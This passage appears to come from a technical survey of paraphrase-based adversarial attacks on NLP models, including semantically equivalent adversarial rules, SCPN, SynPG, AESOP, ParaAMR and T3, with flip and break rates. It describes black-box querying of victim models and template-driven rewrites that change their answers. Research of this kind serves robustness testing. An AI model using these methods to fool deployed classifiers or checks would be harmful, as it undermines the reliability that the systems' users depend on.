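Two sentences count as equivalent if the score is at least τ = 0.0008. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether candidate adversaries had kept their meaning, then chose the threshold that best separated those that had from those that hadn't. "Good movie" has a probability of 0.35, so a paraphrase of it needs a probability of at least 0.35 × 0.0008 = 0.00028. "Good film" passes easily. "Movie good" also passes, since its probability in the slides is 0.001, which gives a score of about 0.0029. The slides' probabilities are probably only illustrative, but the threshold is clearly lenient, since it accepts a paraphrase up to 1,250 times less probable than the original.

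The threshold needs some leniency because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose each changed word is a tenth as probable as the word it replaces, and the other words' probabilities stay the same. Three changes then give a score of 0.001, which passes, and a fourth lowers it to 0.0001, which fails. The threshold therefore limits the amount of rewording as well as the loss of meaning, and a faithful paraphrase with many unusual words can fall below it.

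Mallinson and colleagues had used a different correction, P(*x′* | *x*) / (P(*x′* | *x*) + P(*x′* | *x′*)), as one of several inputs to a similarity model. A sentence with rare words has a low probability whatever the source, so this correction accounts for how hard the paraphrase is to reproduce from itself. Ribeiro and colleagues' score corrects only for the original, which may be one reason for the bias towards common words that they report.

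To find an adversary, the method generates paraphrases and submits them to the victim model until the answer changes or the score drops below the threshold. In one example, a model that answers questions about photographs responded "pink" to "What color is the tray?" It answered "green" to four paraphrases, listed here from the highest score to the lowest:

- "What colour is the tray?"
- "Which color is the tray?"
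- "What color is it?"
- "How color is tray?"

Ribeiro and colleagues consider the first two equivalent to the original, the third close enough to be useful, and the last ungrammatical. The third works only if the photograph makes clear what "it" refers to. The search is a black-box attack.

### From one adversary to a rule

A developer is unlikely to read thousands of individual adversarial examples, and patterns in them are hard to see. The method therefore turns each example into several candidate rules of the form *a → c*, which replace the first occurrence of *a* in a sentence with *c*. For example, the change from "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" could produce the rules *What → Which* and *What color → Which color*.

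1. The shortest stretch of text that accounts for the change gives the rule *What → Which*.
2. Adding the neighbouring word gives *What color → Which color*.
3. Replacing words with their parts of speech gives *What NOUN → Which NOUN* and *WP color → Which color*, where WP stands for a question pronoun such as "what" or "who".

A part-of-speech tag can appear on the right of a rule only if it matches one on the left, since the program has to copy the word from the sentence. The three steps balance the number of questions a rule applies to against the risk of producing a bad one. *What → Which* applies to the most questions, but it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" *What color → Which color* avoids this error but applies to few questions. *What NOUN → Which NOUN* applies to any question with a noun right after "What".

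A filter then removes rules that too often change the meaning. It requires

E[SemEq(*x, r(x)*)] ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.1,

where *r(x)* is the sentence after rule *r* has changed it. In other words, at least 90% of the rewritten sentences must be equivalent to their originals. *What → Which* fails this test. No person takes part at this stage, so equivalence here means only a semantic score of at least 0.0008.

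### Choosing a small set

Many of the remaining rules overlap. If a user is willing to read at most *B* rules, the method looks for the set *R* of that size with the highest value of

Σₓ max_{r ∈ R} S(*x, r(x)*) · SEA(*x, r(x)*)

As before, SEA is 1 for a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the inputs in a validation set, data held back from training. For each input, only the best-scoring adversary counts, so a second rule that produces an adversary for the same input adds little or nothing.

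For example, suppose every adversary scores 0.5. *What NOUN → Which NOUN* breaks questions 1, 2 and 3, *What color → Which color* breaks questions 1 and 2, and *color → colour* breaks only question 4. On their own, the three rules have values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Once the first rule is chosen, the second adds nothing and the third adds 0.5, so the first and third rules make the better pair.

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The program instead repeatedly adds the rule with the largest gain. This greedy method works reasonably well because the total is monotone (an extra rule never lowers it) and submodular (the gain from a given rule can only shrink as the set grows). At each step, some rule therefore closes at least 1/*B* of the gap between the current total and the best possible one. After *B* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)^*B*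 of the best total, which is less than 1/*e*, so the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best total.

This guarantee applies only to the choice among candidate rules. If a rule passes because its semantic score is wrong, the greedy method may choose it because it changes so many answers. As a last step, a person therefore reads the rules and rejects the bad ones.

### How many answers the rules change

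Ribeiro and colleagues measured each rule's flip rate, the share of the victim model's originally correct validation answers that become wrong when the rule is applied. They tested a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, the reading model BiDAF, and fastText, a simple sentiment classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Task | Rule | Example of the result | Flip rate |
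|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | *? → ??* | "How long is the Rhine??" | 3% |
| Reading comprehension | *What VBZ → What's* | "What's the NASUWT?" | 2% |
| Reading comprehension | *What VERB → So what VERB* | "So what is a new trend in teaching?" | 2% |
| Reading comprehension | *What NOUN → Which NOUN* | "Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879?" | 1% |
| Questions about images | *What NOUN → Which NOUN* | "Which color is the jet?" | 3.9% |
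| Questions about images | *WP VBZ → WP's* | "Who's holding the baby" | 3.3% |
| Questions about images | *color → colour* | "What colour is the tray?" | 2.2% |
| Questions about images | *ADV is → ADV's* | "Where's the jet?" | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | *is → was* | "Ray Charles was legendary." | 4% |
| Sentiment | *movie → film* | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked." | 2% |
| Sentiment | *film → movie* | "Excellent movie." | 1% |
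| Sentiment | *DET NOUN is → it is* | "It is terrible" | 1% |

VBZ stands for a present-tense verb such as "is" or "has", ADV stands for a question adverb such as "where", and DET stands for a word such as "the". Adding a second question mark changed BiDAF's answer about the length of the Rhine from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000", which is Cologne's population and appears in the same paragraph.

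The training data probably explains some of the failures. The image model was trained only on questions beginning with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" and "how", so "which" was new to it. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the failures on "colour" come from American spelling in the data. In the sentiment examples, "film" turns negative predictions positive and "movie" turns positive ones negative, so fastText probably learned to associate "film" with better reviews.

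The four rules for the image model together flip more than 10% of its predictions. The model already chose the wrong one of four answers on 44.4% of the unaltered validation questions, so many of its correct answers may have scored only slightly above the alternatives, and a small change could reverse them.

The flip rate also combines how many inputs a rule applies to with how often it succeeds when it applies. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a write-up of a reading group's discussion of the paper, points out that *color → colour* might flip only 2.2% of the answers because only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", in which case it would succeed every time. The rule *? → ??* applies to nearly every question but usually leaves BiDAF's answer unchanged. A developer can therefore use the flip rate to judge how many users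 a bug will affect, but not to rank the rules by how badly the model handles each change.

### The experts' own rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could discover such rules themselves by recruiting 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The participants wrote search-and-replace rules for the image model and the sentiment classifier, with about 15 minutes suggested for each. An interface immediately showed them how many correct answers each rule flipped and listed the altered sentences. They then submitted their best set of at most ten rules.

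Afterwards they read 20 of the method's rules for each task, one at a time, and accepted those they considered semantically equivalent. Only each participant's first ten accepted rules counted.

| | Questions about images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by the method's rules that they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
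| Correct answers flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging the method's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Rules accepted out of 20, on average | 8.69 | 17.32 |

The accepted rules flipped 4.7 times as many answers as the experts' own rules on images and 3.3 times as many on sentiment. Part of this advantage came from search effort, because the program could try paraphrases of every validation input, while the experts had 15 minutes. Only 50% of the experts tried using parts of speech for images, and 36% for sentiment. According to Ribeiro's doctoral dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), one participant wrote six rules to contract "is" after "what", "how", "who", "where", "when" and "why". Two rules with tags, one for pronouns and one for adverbs, would have covered all six and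 left more of the ten rule slots free. Nie adds that linguistics students would have been better experts for this task.

The experts' judgements also test the automatic filter, which did badly on images. The experts rejected more than half of the image rules, although every rule they saw should already have met the 90% requirement. One rejected rule deleted "on" after a verb and produced "What are the planes parked?" Another changed "are" to "is" and produced "Where is the water bottles". Ribeiro and colleagues say that the semantic score doesn't penalise changes of preposition enough. Only four image rules were approved by at least 20 experts, compared with 16 sentiment rules. The researchers later retrained the models using these rules. The count of four may be slightly low because the experts didn't all see the same 20 rules, since the program recomputed the remaining list whenever someone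 rejected one.

### Does "was" mean the same as "is"?

The most damaging sentiment rule in the table replaces "is" with "was". Ribeiro argues that this preserves meaning for sentiment analysis and for questions about images, but not for reading comprehension if the passage discusses both the past and the present. "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" may then have different answers. One reason he gives for having a person check the rules is that their validity depends on the task.

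The two tenses don't mean exactly the same thing in a review either. "The show was good" can suggest that the show has ended or got worse, and only the sentiment label reliably stays the same.

The rule *DET NOUN is → it is* has a similar problem. Replacing "The movie is terrible" with "It is terrible" barely changes the meaning, since a reader of a film review will assume that "it" is the film. But the rule also changes "The dialog is atrocious" to "It is atrocious", which a reader will probably take as a complaint about the whole film. Both versions are negative, so the example is still valid for sentiment analysis, but it would be invalid in a task that asked what the reviewer disliked.

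At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted both rules, although they were told to accept only semantically equivalent ones. They seem to have judged whether the sentiment stayed the same. This probably also helps explain why they accepted twice as many rules for sentiment as for images, since a review can lose a lot of detail and still be negative. The rules therefore fit the looser definition of an adversarial example, in which the label has to stay the same, better than they fit Ribeiro and colleagues' formula. The classifier's errors are still real, but anyone who applies the rules to another task has to check them again.

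Nie reports a more general objection from the reading group, that semantic equivalence is very hard to define because linguistics has no precise and objective definition of meaning. In practice, crowdworkers decide what counts as equivalent in this method, both when they set the threshold and when they judge the results.

### Crowdworkers and the size of the edits

A separate study compared the single adversaries with ones written by people, using 100 correctly answered inputs from each of the same two tasks. For each input, three crowdworkers each had ten attempts to change the model's answer with a rewrite that kept the meaning. Each worker then chose their successful rewrite that was closest to the original. The automatic condition used the method's highest-scoring adversary, and in a third condition workers picked the closest of its top five. At least ten other workers rated each result's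 similarity to the original from 1 to 5, and a median of 4 or more counted as equivalent.

| Share of 300 comparisons with an equivalent adversary | Questions about images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a crowdworker | 33.7% | 25.3% |
| Top-scoring output of the method | 36% | 26% |
| Picked by a crowdworker from the method's top five | 45% | 33% |

The first two rows are practically equal. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the method's single top-scoring adversary for each input with the attempts of three workers, so the 300 comparisons contain at most 100 different automatic outputs. Letting a person choose from the method's top five adversaries brought a larger gain. On images, this combined approach succeeded where the unaided worker failed in 72 comparisons, and the reverse happened in 38. A good adversary was often among the top five without being first, so the score is more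 useful for making a shortlist than for picking one adversary from it.

In about a third of the comparisons between crowdworkers and the automatic method, only one of the two succeeded, because they made very different changes. The automatic adversaries differed from their originals by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about images and 9.0 for sentiment analysis, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for the crowdworkers' adversaries. Typical automatic edits changed "men" to "males", "kind" to "sort" and "They are" to "They're". Crowdworkers changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" and "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". They also added details from the image, expanding "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?"

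The paraphraser rewrites whole sentences, but most of its successful attacks are little more than word substitutions. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to translation models, which tend to keep the structure of the original. Mallinson and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their own system, even though they had reranked its output to favour sentences unlike the original. On a measure that rewards similarity to human paraphrases and penalises similarity to the original, their system scored about 0.30 and the human paraphrases 0.60. The attack instead favours sentences close to the original, because it selects the adversary with the highest probability relative to the original.

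Rules narrow the range further because each one replaces a single unbroken stretch of text. A change from active to passive would need a rule that spans most of the sentence, and such a rule would seldom match another sentence. The method also can't handle longer inputs, since the paraphrasers of the time were inaccurate on long texts. Mallinson and colleagues' system made errors even within one sentence. For example, it paraphrased a remark that 60% of the land in Inner Mongolia is desert as "60% of the desert is desert".

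## Paraphrasing a sentence into a chosen syntactic form

Iyyer and colleagues measured how often back-translation with a Czech-English model keeps the structure of the original sentence. They found that 28.7% of the paraphrases had the same parse template as the original, and only 11.1% had the template of a reference paraphrase. Their system, the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), is designed to paraphrase a sentence to fit a template that the user supplies.

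### Fifty million paraphrase pairs

To learn this task, a network needs many pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built a corpus of such pairs, *ParaNMT-50M*, from CzEng, a collection of more than 51 million Czech sentences with English counterparts. They used a translation model to translate each Czech sentence into English, then paired the result with its existing English counterpart. Each sentence is machine-translated only once, so neither half of a pair is a copy of the other. One pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good". Another is "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you", which mean the same thing only in some contexts. The translation took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

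Wieting and Gimpel preferred CzEng to three other Czech-English collections partly because its sentences vary more in structure. They measured this variety by the entropy of the parse templates, −Σ P(*t*) log P(*t*), which rises when a text uses many templates in fairly equal proportions. The entropy was 4.1 for CzEng and 3.0 for the formulaic proceedings of the European Parliament. Much of CzEng is film subtitles, and its sentences average 13 words, compared with 24 to 26 in the other collections. Wieting and Gimpel suspected that short sentences also gave better translations.

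The corpus is noisy. Two experts rated 500 pairs, 100 from each of five ranges of an automatic similarity score. In the highest range, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, and in the lowest range only 2 did. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that about 30 million pairs are good paraphrases by this standard. The other 20 million or so are looser or mistaken, and some of them come from Czech and English sentences that were wrongly paired.

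### Turning a parse into an instruction

These pairs had no labels for the structural changes they contain, and adding them by hand would have been impossible, so Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser over the pairs. For a pair of sentences *s₁* and *s₂* with parses *p₁* and *p₂*, the network receives *s₁* and *p₂* and learns to produce *s₂*. They also included every pair in reverse, so that the network wouldn't learn only to imitate the translation model's output. Because the corpus was so large, they chose a fast parser over a more accurate one, so some of the target parses are wrong.

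The network reads sequences, so each tree has to become a line of symbols. The linearised parse keeps the brackets and labels and drops the words. For "She drove home." it is

`(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`

and the parse template is just `(S(NP)(VP)(.))`. The full parse fixes the number of words in the sentence and the part of speech of each one. The template says only that a subject comes before a verb phrase, and either part could be one word long or twenty.

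### Two networks in sequence

SCPN has an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the paraphrase one word at a time. Both are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that keeps an internal state and updates it after each item in a sequence. At step *t* the decoder computes its new state as

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

where the semicolons join three vectors end to end:

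- w_{t−1} represents the previous word of the paraphrase.
- a_t summarises the original sentence.
- z_t summarises the target parse.

An ordinary paraphrasing network has the first two inputs, and SCPN adds z_t. This vector is an average of the encoded symbols of the linearised parse, weighted according to the decoder's previous state h_{t−1}. Because the weights change at every step, the decoder can focus on the part of the tree it is currently filling. A single fixed vector would have to summarise the whole parse, which is difficult when a parse can have hundreds of symbols. The decoder can also copy words directly from the original sentence.

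To check the effect of z_t, Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without it. Its output had the same template as its input in 38.6% of cases, an even higher share than for the translation model.

A full parse is an awkward thing to ask of a user, since it describes a sentence that doesn't exist yet. But SCPN did badly when it received only a template. It often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences, apparently because it relies on the full parse for the length of the sentence and the order of the clauses. Iyyer and colleagues therefore trained a separate network with the same architecture, the parse generator, to expand templates into full parses. A paraphrase then takes four steps:

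1. A parser produces the parse *p₁* of the original sentence *s₁*.
2. The parse generator takes *p₁* and the template and writes a full target parse.
3. SCPN takes *s₁* and this target parse and writes the paraphrase.
4. Two filters discard paraphrases that seem to have lost the meaning.

The parse generator doesn't take the original sentence's words as input, so it has to build the new sentence's structure from the grammar of the original.

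One of the filters requires an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5 between the two sentences, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The other requires a similarity of at least 0.7, measured as the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors. Iyyer and colleagues set both thresholds after looking at the results of different choices. The vectors come from Wieting and Gimpel, who trained a function *g* from sentences to vectors by minimising

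max(0, δ − cos(*g(s)*, *g(s′)*) + cos(*g(s)*, *g(t)*))

over the paraphrase pairs (*s*, *s′*) in their corpus. Here *t* is a distractor, the most similar sentence to *s* among the other pairs in the batch, and δ is 0.4. The loss reaches zero once the paraphrase is closer to *s* than the distractor is, by a margin of 0.4.

These filters can catch a paraphrase that drops half the sentence or brings in unrelated words. They are much worse at catching a change in who did what to whom. The function *g* averages vectors for words and three-letter strings, so it gives nearly the same result for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The two sentences also share all their words. The filter and the paraphraser also learned from the same corpus, so a mistake that is common there may get past both.

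### One sentence, two templates

Iyyer and colleagues paraphrase the sentence "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes." using several syntactic templates. In these templates, SBAR stands for a subordinate clause and IN for a preposition.

| Template | Output |
|---|---|
| `S → SBAR , NP VP` | "When the time comes, you'll be a great thief." |
| `S → NP IN NP NP VP` | "Look at the time the thief comes." |

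The upper template suits the sentence, which already contains a subordinate clause, "when the time comes", that SCPN only has to move to the front. The meaning still shifts a little, because an impression ("you seem to be") becomes a prediction ("you'll be"), and "thief" is a broader term than "burglar". A sentiment label would still be correct after these changes, but an entailment label might not be.

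The lower template requires a noun phrase, a preposition, two more noun phrases and a verb phrase. There is no natural way to say the same thing in that order, but SCPN fills the slots anyway. If "look" counts as a noun, the output fits the template exactly: "look", "at", "the time", "the thief", "comes". The output omits both the person being addressed and the compliment.

A question template produced "Can I get a good burglar when the time comes?" This sentence has a different meaning from the original, but it is harder to filter out than nonsense because it is fluent and shares most of the original's words.

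### Quality and control

Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 paraphrase pairs. For both SCPN and plain back-translation, Iyyer and colleagues included only outputs that passed the filters and had a different template from the original.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with the true parse of a reference paraphrase | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
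| SCPN with a template | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

With so few pairs, these differences are too small to rank the systems. Controlling the structure doesn't seem to have reduced quality much, but almost one in five of the outputs that passed the filters wasn't a paraphrase. The ratings also leave out the outputs that the filters removed.

Iyyer and colleagues measured how well SCPN controls syntax by parsing its outputs and counting how often their templates exactly matched the requested ones. They matched in 64.5% of cases when SCPN was given the true parse of a reference paraphrase, and in 51.6% when it was given a parse from the parse generator. The parse generator followed the template 99.9% of the time, so the mismatches arise when SCPN turns those parses into words. Below the top two levels, the generated parses sometimes have missing or reordered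 phrases, and Iyyer and colleagues suspect that this causes the decoder to make mistakes. Exact match is strict, and many failures differ from the target by a single phrase.

Parsing errors can also change the meaning of the paraphrase. In one sentence, Grishanov thinks that Zacharias didn't deserve to die, and "he was aware of the huge irony of his situation". The parser misread the sentence and produced a poor template. The paraphrase omits Grishanov, so "he" now refers to Zacharias.

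### Ten templates per sentence

For the attack, Iyyer and colleagues randomly chose ten of the twenty most frequent templates in the corpus. They paraphrased each held-out example with these ten templates and measured the victim model's break rate. For comparison, they used the ten most probable outputs of back-translation.

| Dataset | Task | Broken by SCPN | Broken by back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
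| SST, sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative? | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| SICK, short and simple sentence pairs | Entails, contradicts or neutral? | 33.8% | 20.4% |

On SICK they rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. Not all of SCPN's adversarial examples are valid, since crowdworkers gave the original label to only about 77% of them on each task.

SCPN's successful rewrites differ from those of back-translation. SCPN turned "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which changed the sentiment classifier's prediction. A typical success for back-translation kept the structure of a review and replaced "far more pleasurable" with "much more enjoyable". One SCPN rewrite is less convincing because it dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a favourable review, removing some of the evidence for classifying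 it as positive.

SCPN's advantage probably comes partly from the variety of its paraphrases. The most probable translations of a sentence are often near-copies, while ten templates can give the sentence up to ten different structures. Iyyer and colleagues also tried a search method that forces the translations to differ, but crowdworkers judged 49% of its outputs not to be paraphrases.

Iyyer and colleagues selected templates at random and generated the paraphrases with SCPN, without using the victim model's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, keep querying the victim until its answer changes. SCPN's paraphrases can therefore be reused against any model. A method that chose templates based on the victim's answers would probably break more examples, and Iyyer and colleagues suggest this as future work.

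The victim models were also small bidirectional LSTMs trained on small datasets, with test accuracies of 83.1% on SST and 82.1% on SICK, so we can infer little about current models from their break rates. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, repeated the attack on a classifier with 91.9% accuracy on a version of the same sentiment data. With only five paraphrases per example, SCPN still broke 46.7% of the examples. It also broke 52.8% in MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, and 58.3% in RTE, an entailment dataset. But Huang and Chang didn't have people check the rewrites, and on the last two tasks a loose paraphrase can easily change the correct answer.

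### Training without paraphrase pairs

Huang and Chang's own system, SynPG, needs no paraphrase pairs, which are expensive to collect in many languages and subject areas. It learns from single sentences. A program splits each sentence *x* into an unordered list of its words, x̄, and its linearised parse, p_x. The network then has to put the sentence back together, by minimising

L = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ = xᵢ | x̄, p_x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

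Since the word list has no order, the network must get word order from the parse. To paraphrase a sentence, the user supplies the same words with a different parse. For example, SynPG turned "These children are gonna die if we don't act now" into "If we don't act now, these children will die." During training, each word is also dropped from the list with a probability of 40%, which teaches the network to generate words that are missing from its input.

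Removing the word order from the input sentence is essential. Huang and Chang trained another network on the ordered sentence together with its parse, and it learned to copy the sentence and ignore the parse. Its outputs matched the target template 33.5% of the time, about the same as repeating the input (33.6%). SynPG matched 71.0% with full parses and 54.1% with templates. SCPN, which was trained on paraphrase pairs, matched 83.9% with full parses on the same test.

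The drawback is that the network's input no longer shows who did what to whom. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" have the same word list and the same parse, so SynPG receives identical input for both. Huang and Chang acknowledge that word order affects meaning and rely on the decoder having learned which subjects usually go with which verbs. That helps when only one noun is a likely subject, as with a woman and an umbrella, but not when both are, as with a judge and a lawyer. Crowdworkers rated 44.3% of SynPG's outputs as grammatical paraphrases, compared with 63.6% for back-translation, which seldom changed the structure.

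Templates can also require content that the original doesn't have. Given "She doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" and a template that opens with an adverb, the network produced "Perhaps she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood." The added adverb turned a statement of fact into a guess.

### Choosing templates that suit the sentence

SCPN and SynPG apply the same fixed list of templates to every sentence. *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases* (2020) describes a system, SGCP, that takes the structure from an example sentence instead, but then somebody has to find a suitable example. Sun, Ma and Peng (2021), in *AESOP*, automate the choice by looking up how people and translation models have restructured similar sentences before:

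1. Cut the parse of the original sentence down to its top levels.
2. Find the most similar cut-down parses among the source sentences of the training pairs. The similarity is a weighted sum of three measures of the overlap between the linearised parses.
3. For each of these, list the parses of its paraphrases in the training data and draw from the list at random, in proportion to frequency.

The probability of drawing a target parse T_t for a source parse T_s is the number of times the two occur together, divided by the number of times T_s occurs with any target. The generator is BART, a pretrained language model. It writes out the target parse before the paraphrase, which improved how well it preserved meaning and followed the chosen syntax.

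Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers judge ten outputs for each of 50 sentences from two datasets, one drawn from the ParaNMT corpus and one from questions on Quora. They also ran AESOP with SCPN's fixed templates to separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the template choice.

| Valid paraphrases among ten outputs per sentence | ParaNMT | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 17.4% | 33.0% |
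| AESOP with SCPN's templates | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| AESOP with retrieved templates | 70.6% | 65.0% |

On both datasets, the better generator brought a larger gain than the choice of template, which added 22 points on ParaNMT and 7 on Quora. The retrieved templates also vary in quality. The top-ranked one gave a valid paraphrase for 90% of the ParaNMT sentences and all of the Quora ones. An attacker who uses all ten gets more chances to break the victim model, but the lower-ranked templates are more likely to produce invalid paraphrases.

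SCPN's 17.4% is far below the roughly 80% of outputs that Iyyer and colleagues' workers accepted as paraphrases, grammatical or not. The two studies used different sentences and raters, but the gap is probably mainly because Sun and colleagues kept all ten outputs for every sentence, whereas the earlier workers rated only outputs that had passed the filters. If so, SCPN fails on most combinations of a sentence and a common template, and it depends heavily on discarding the failures.

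AESOP also follows its templates less closely. With the same fixed templates on ParaNMT, the top of the parse tree of its best output was 2.9 edits from the target on average, compared with 0.5 for SCPN. Sun and colleagues observe that SCPN follows the template even when this loses the meaning, while AESOP tends to produce fluent sentences when the template is unreasonable. Some of AESOP's higher validity therefore comes from not following unreasonable templates.

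Sun and colleagues then used AESOP to attack BERT. They collected the paraphrases for which BERT changed a correct answer and asked crowdworkers to relabel them. BERT's new answer matched the new label for 18.6% of the sentiment examples and 46.9% of the RTE examples. In nearly half of the apparently successful attacks on RTE, then, the paraphrase had changed the correct answer, and BERT's new answer was right.

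### Rewording from a graph of meaning

A controlled paraphraser can only learn the structural changes that occur in its training pairs, and back-translated pairs contain relatively few. Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *ParaAMR*, produce more varied pairs with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that writes a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, the edges are relations between them, and the root, called the focus, is the main assertion. For "I know for them to approve this price, they'll need statistical documentation", the focus is "know". A simplified part of the graph looks like this, before and after a program makes "need" the focus:

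```
(know                          (need
  :ARG0 i                        :ARG1-of (know
  :ARG1 (need                                :ARG0 i)
          :ARG0 they             :ARG0 they
          :ARG1 documentation))  :ARG1 documentation)
```

ARG0 is roughly the one who acts or experiences, and ARG1 is what the action or state concerns. Both versions have the same connections, except that the edge between "know" and "need" has changed direction, which the suffix "-of" marks. A language model then turns the altered graph into a sentence. The model tends to put the focus near the beginning of the sentence, so changing the focus usually changes the structure. One result was "They need statistical documentation to approve these prices, I know." A final filter removes sentences to which another language model assigns too low a probability.

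Huang and colleagues applied this method to 15.5 million sentences and obtained an average of 6.9 paraphrases for each. The parse trees of the original and the paraphrase differ by 22.1 edits on average, compared with 13.9 in ParaNMT. The difference was smaller when people rated the diversity of 300 pairs from each corpus on a scale from 1 to 3, with averages of 1.90 for the new corpus and 1.78 for ParaNMT. Raters found that important information had changed in 26.3% of the new pairs and 24.6% of the ParaNMT pairs, so the extra variety brought little additional loss of meaning, though neither corpus preserves meaning very reliably.

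The errors have different sources. The Czech route turned "price" into "award" in the same example, probably because of an ambiguous word. A method that doesn't use a second language avoids this. The graph route changed "this price" to "these prices". When Huang and colleagues retrained a model of SCPN's type on the new corpus, its outputs were slightly closer to human paraphrases, and the overlap score on the Quora questions rose from 47.4 to 48.5 out of 100.

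### Syntactic control with large language models

A large language model can paraphrase without special training, but it has more trouble following a given parse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023), AESOP, a model with 140 million parameters, beat ChatGPT on every measure of meaning and structure, even when ChatGPT had five worked examples. ChatGPT did better when the prompt showed the structure with an example sentence than with a parse.

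Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, gave GPT-4 a complete parse tree with question marks in place of the words and asked it to fill in the words. The parse of its answer matched the tree exactly in 17.55% of cases without examples and 19.54% with five. More than half of the answers had the wrong number of words. For a tree that fits "There is always a chance", GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has one adjective too many. Even with a correct sentence in the prompt, it matched the tree only 31.78% of the time. These figures can't be compared with SCPN's 51.6%, because matching the top two levels of a tree is much easier than matching the whole tree. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

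Xefteri and colleagues' alternative is to steer a language model while it writes. They want to draw a sentence *y* from the distribution

P(*y* | *t*) = p(*y*) · φ(*t* | *y*) / Z(*t*)

where p(*y*) is the probability of the sentence under the language model, φ(*t* | *y*) is the probability that it has the tree *t* according to a parser, and Z(*t*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this for every possible sentence, so their program approximates it:

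1. It starts several sentences at once, between 6 and 20 in the main experiments.
2. It adds a word to each, and a second model estimates how well each unfinished sentence fits the tree so far.
3. When a few sentences fit much better than the rest, it makes copies of the good ones and drops the others.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the sentences have as many words as the tree.

With this method, the F1 score, which measures how many phrases the target tree and the resulting tree share, rose from 12.31 to 93.69 for GPT-2 large and from 35.33 to about 93 for Llama 3 8B. To reach these scores, the program also had to favour words that fit the next part of speech in the tree, which made GPT-2's sentences repetitive.

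Xefteri and colleagues' method writes any sentence that fits the tree, so it isn't yet a paraphraser. In the formula, p(*y*) could come from a model instructed to paraphrase a given sentence, but they didn't test that. The method also can't work from a template, because it needs a label for every word. An attacker would again need something like SCPN's parse generator to supply the full tree.

Researchers can also prompt a language model for paraphrases. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 batches of 100 sentences and asked for loose paraphrases with a different structure, suggesting changes such as active to passive or main clause to relative clause. The study then kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65, to exclude paraphrases that were too similar to the original. SCPN's filter instead rejects paraphrases with too little overlap, because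 its main risk was losing the meaning.

When a model is asked to paraphrase freely, nobody chooses the structure of each sentence in advance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test of language models that grade other models' answers, using four rewordings of the grading instructions written by Claude 3 Opus. People checked that each rewording still described the same task. The researchers classified the changes afterwards into six overlapping types, such as the syntax of the instruction and the role assigned to the grader. They found no type that consistently made the graders agree more with one another. Either none of the types matters much, or their effects are hard to separate when one rewording contains several of them. With syntactic templates, a researcher could vary sentence structure alone, if the paraphraser follows the template and changes nothing else.

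## Changing a sentence through its encoded syntax tree

T3 changes a sentence's words but keeps its dependency tree, whereas SCPN changes the sentence's structure and tries to keep its meaning. In T3, one neural network encodes the sentence as a vector, an optimiser shifts the vector, and a second network turns the shifted vector back into words. The optimiser uses the victim model's gradients to search for a shift that makes the model give the wrong answer the attacker wants. Wang, Pei and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 as *AdvCodec*, and Wang and colleagues republished it in 2020 as *T3*.

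T3 is an appended-sentence attack, like AddSent. It alters a separate sentence, the seed, and adds the result to the text. The added sentence needn't mean the same as the seed. The 2020 abstract discusses the difficulty of preserving a text's original meaning, which can wrongly suggest that T3 paraphrases its input.

| | SCPN | T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text that changes | The input sentence | A separate sentence, added to the input |
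| Syntax | A new template | The dependency tree of the seed, unchanged |
| What should stay the same | The meaning of the sentence | The correct answer for the whole text |
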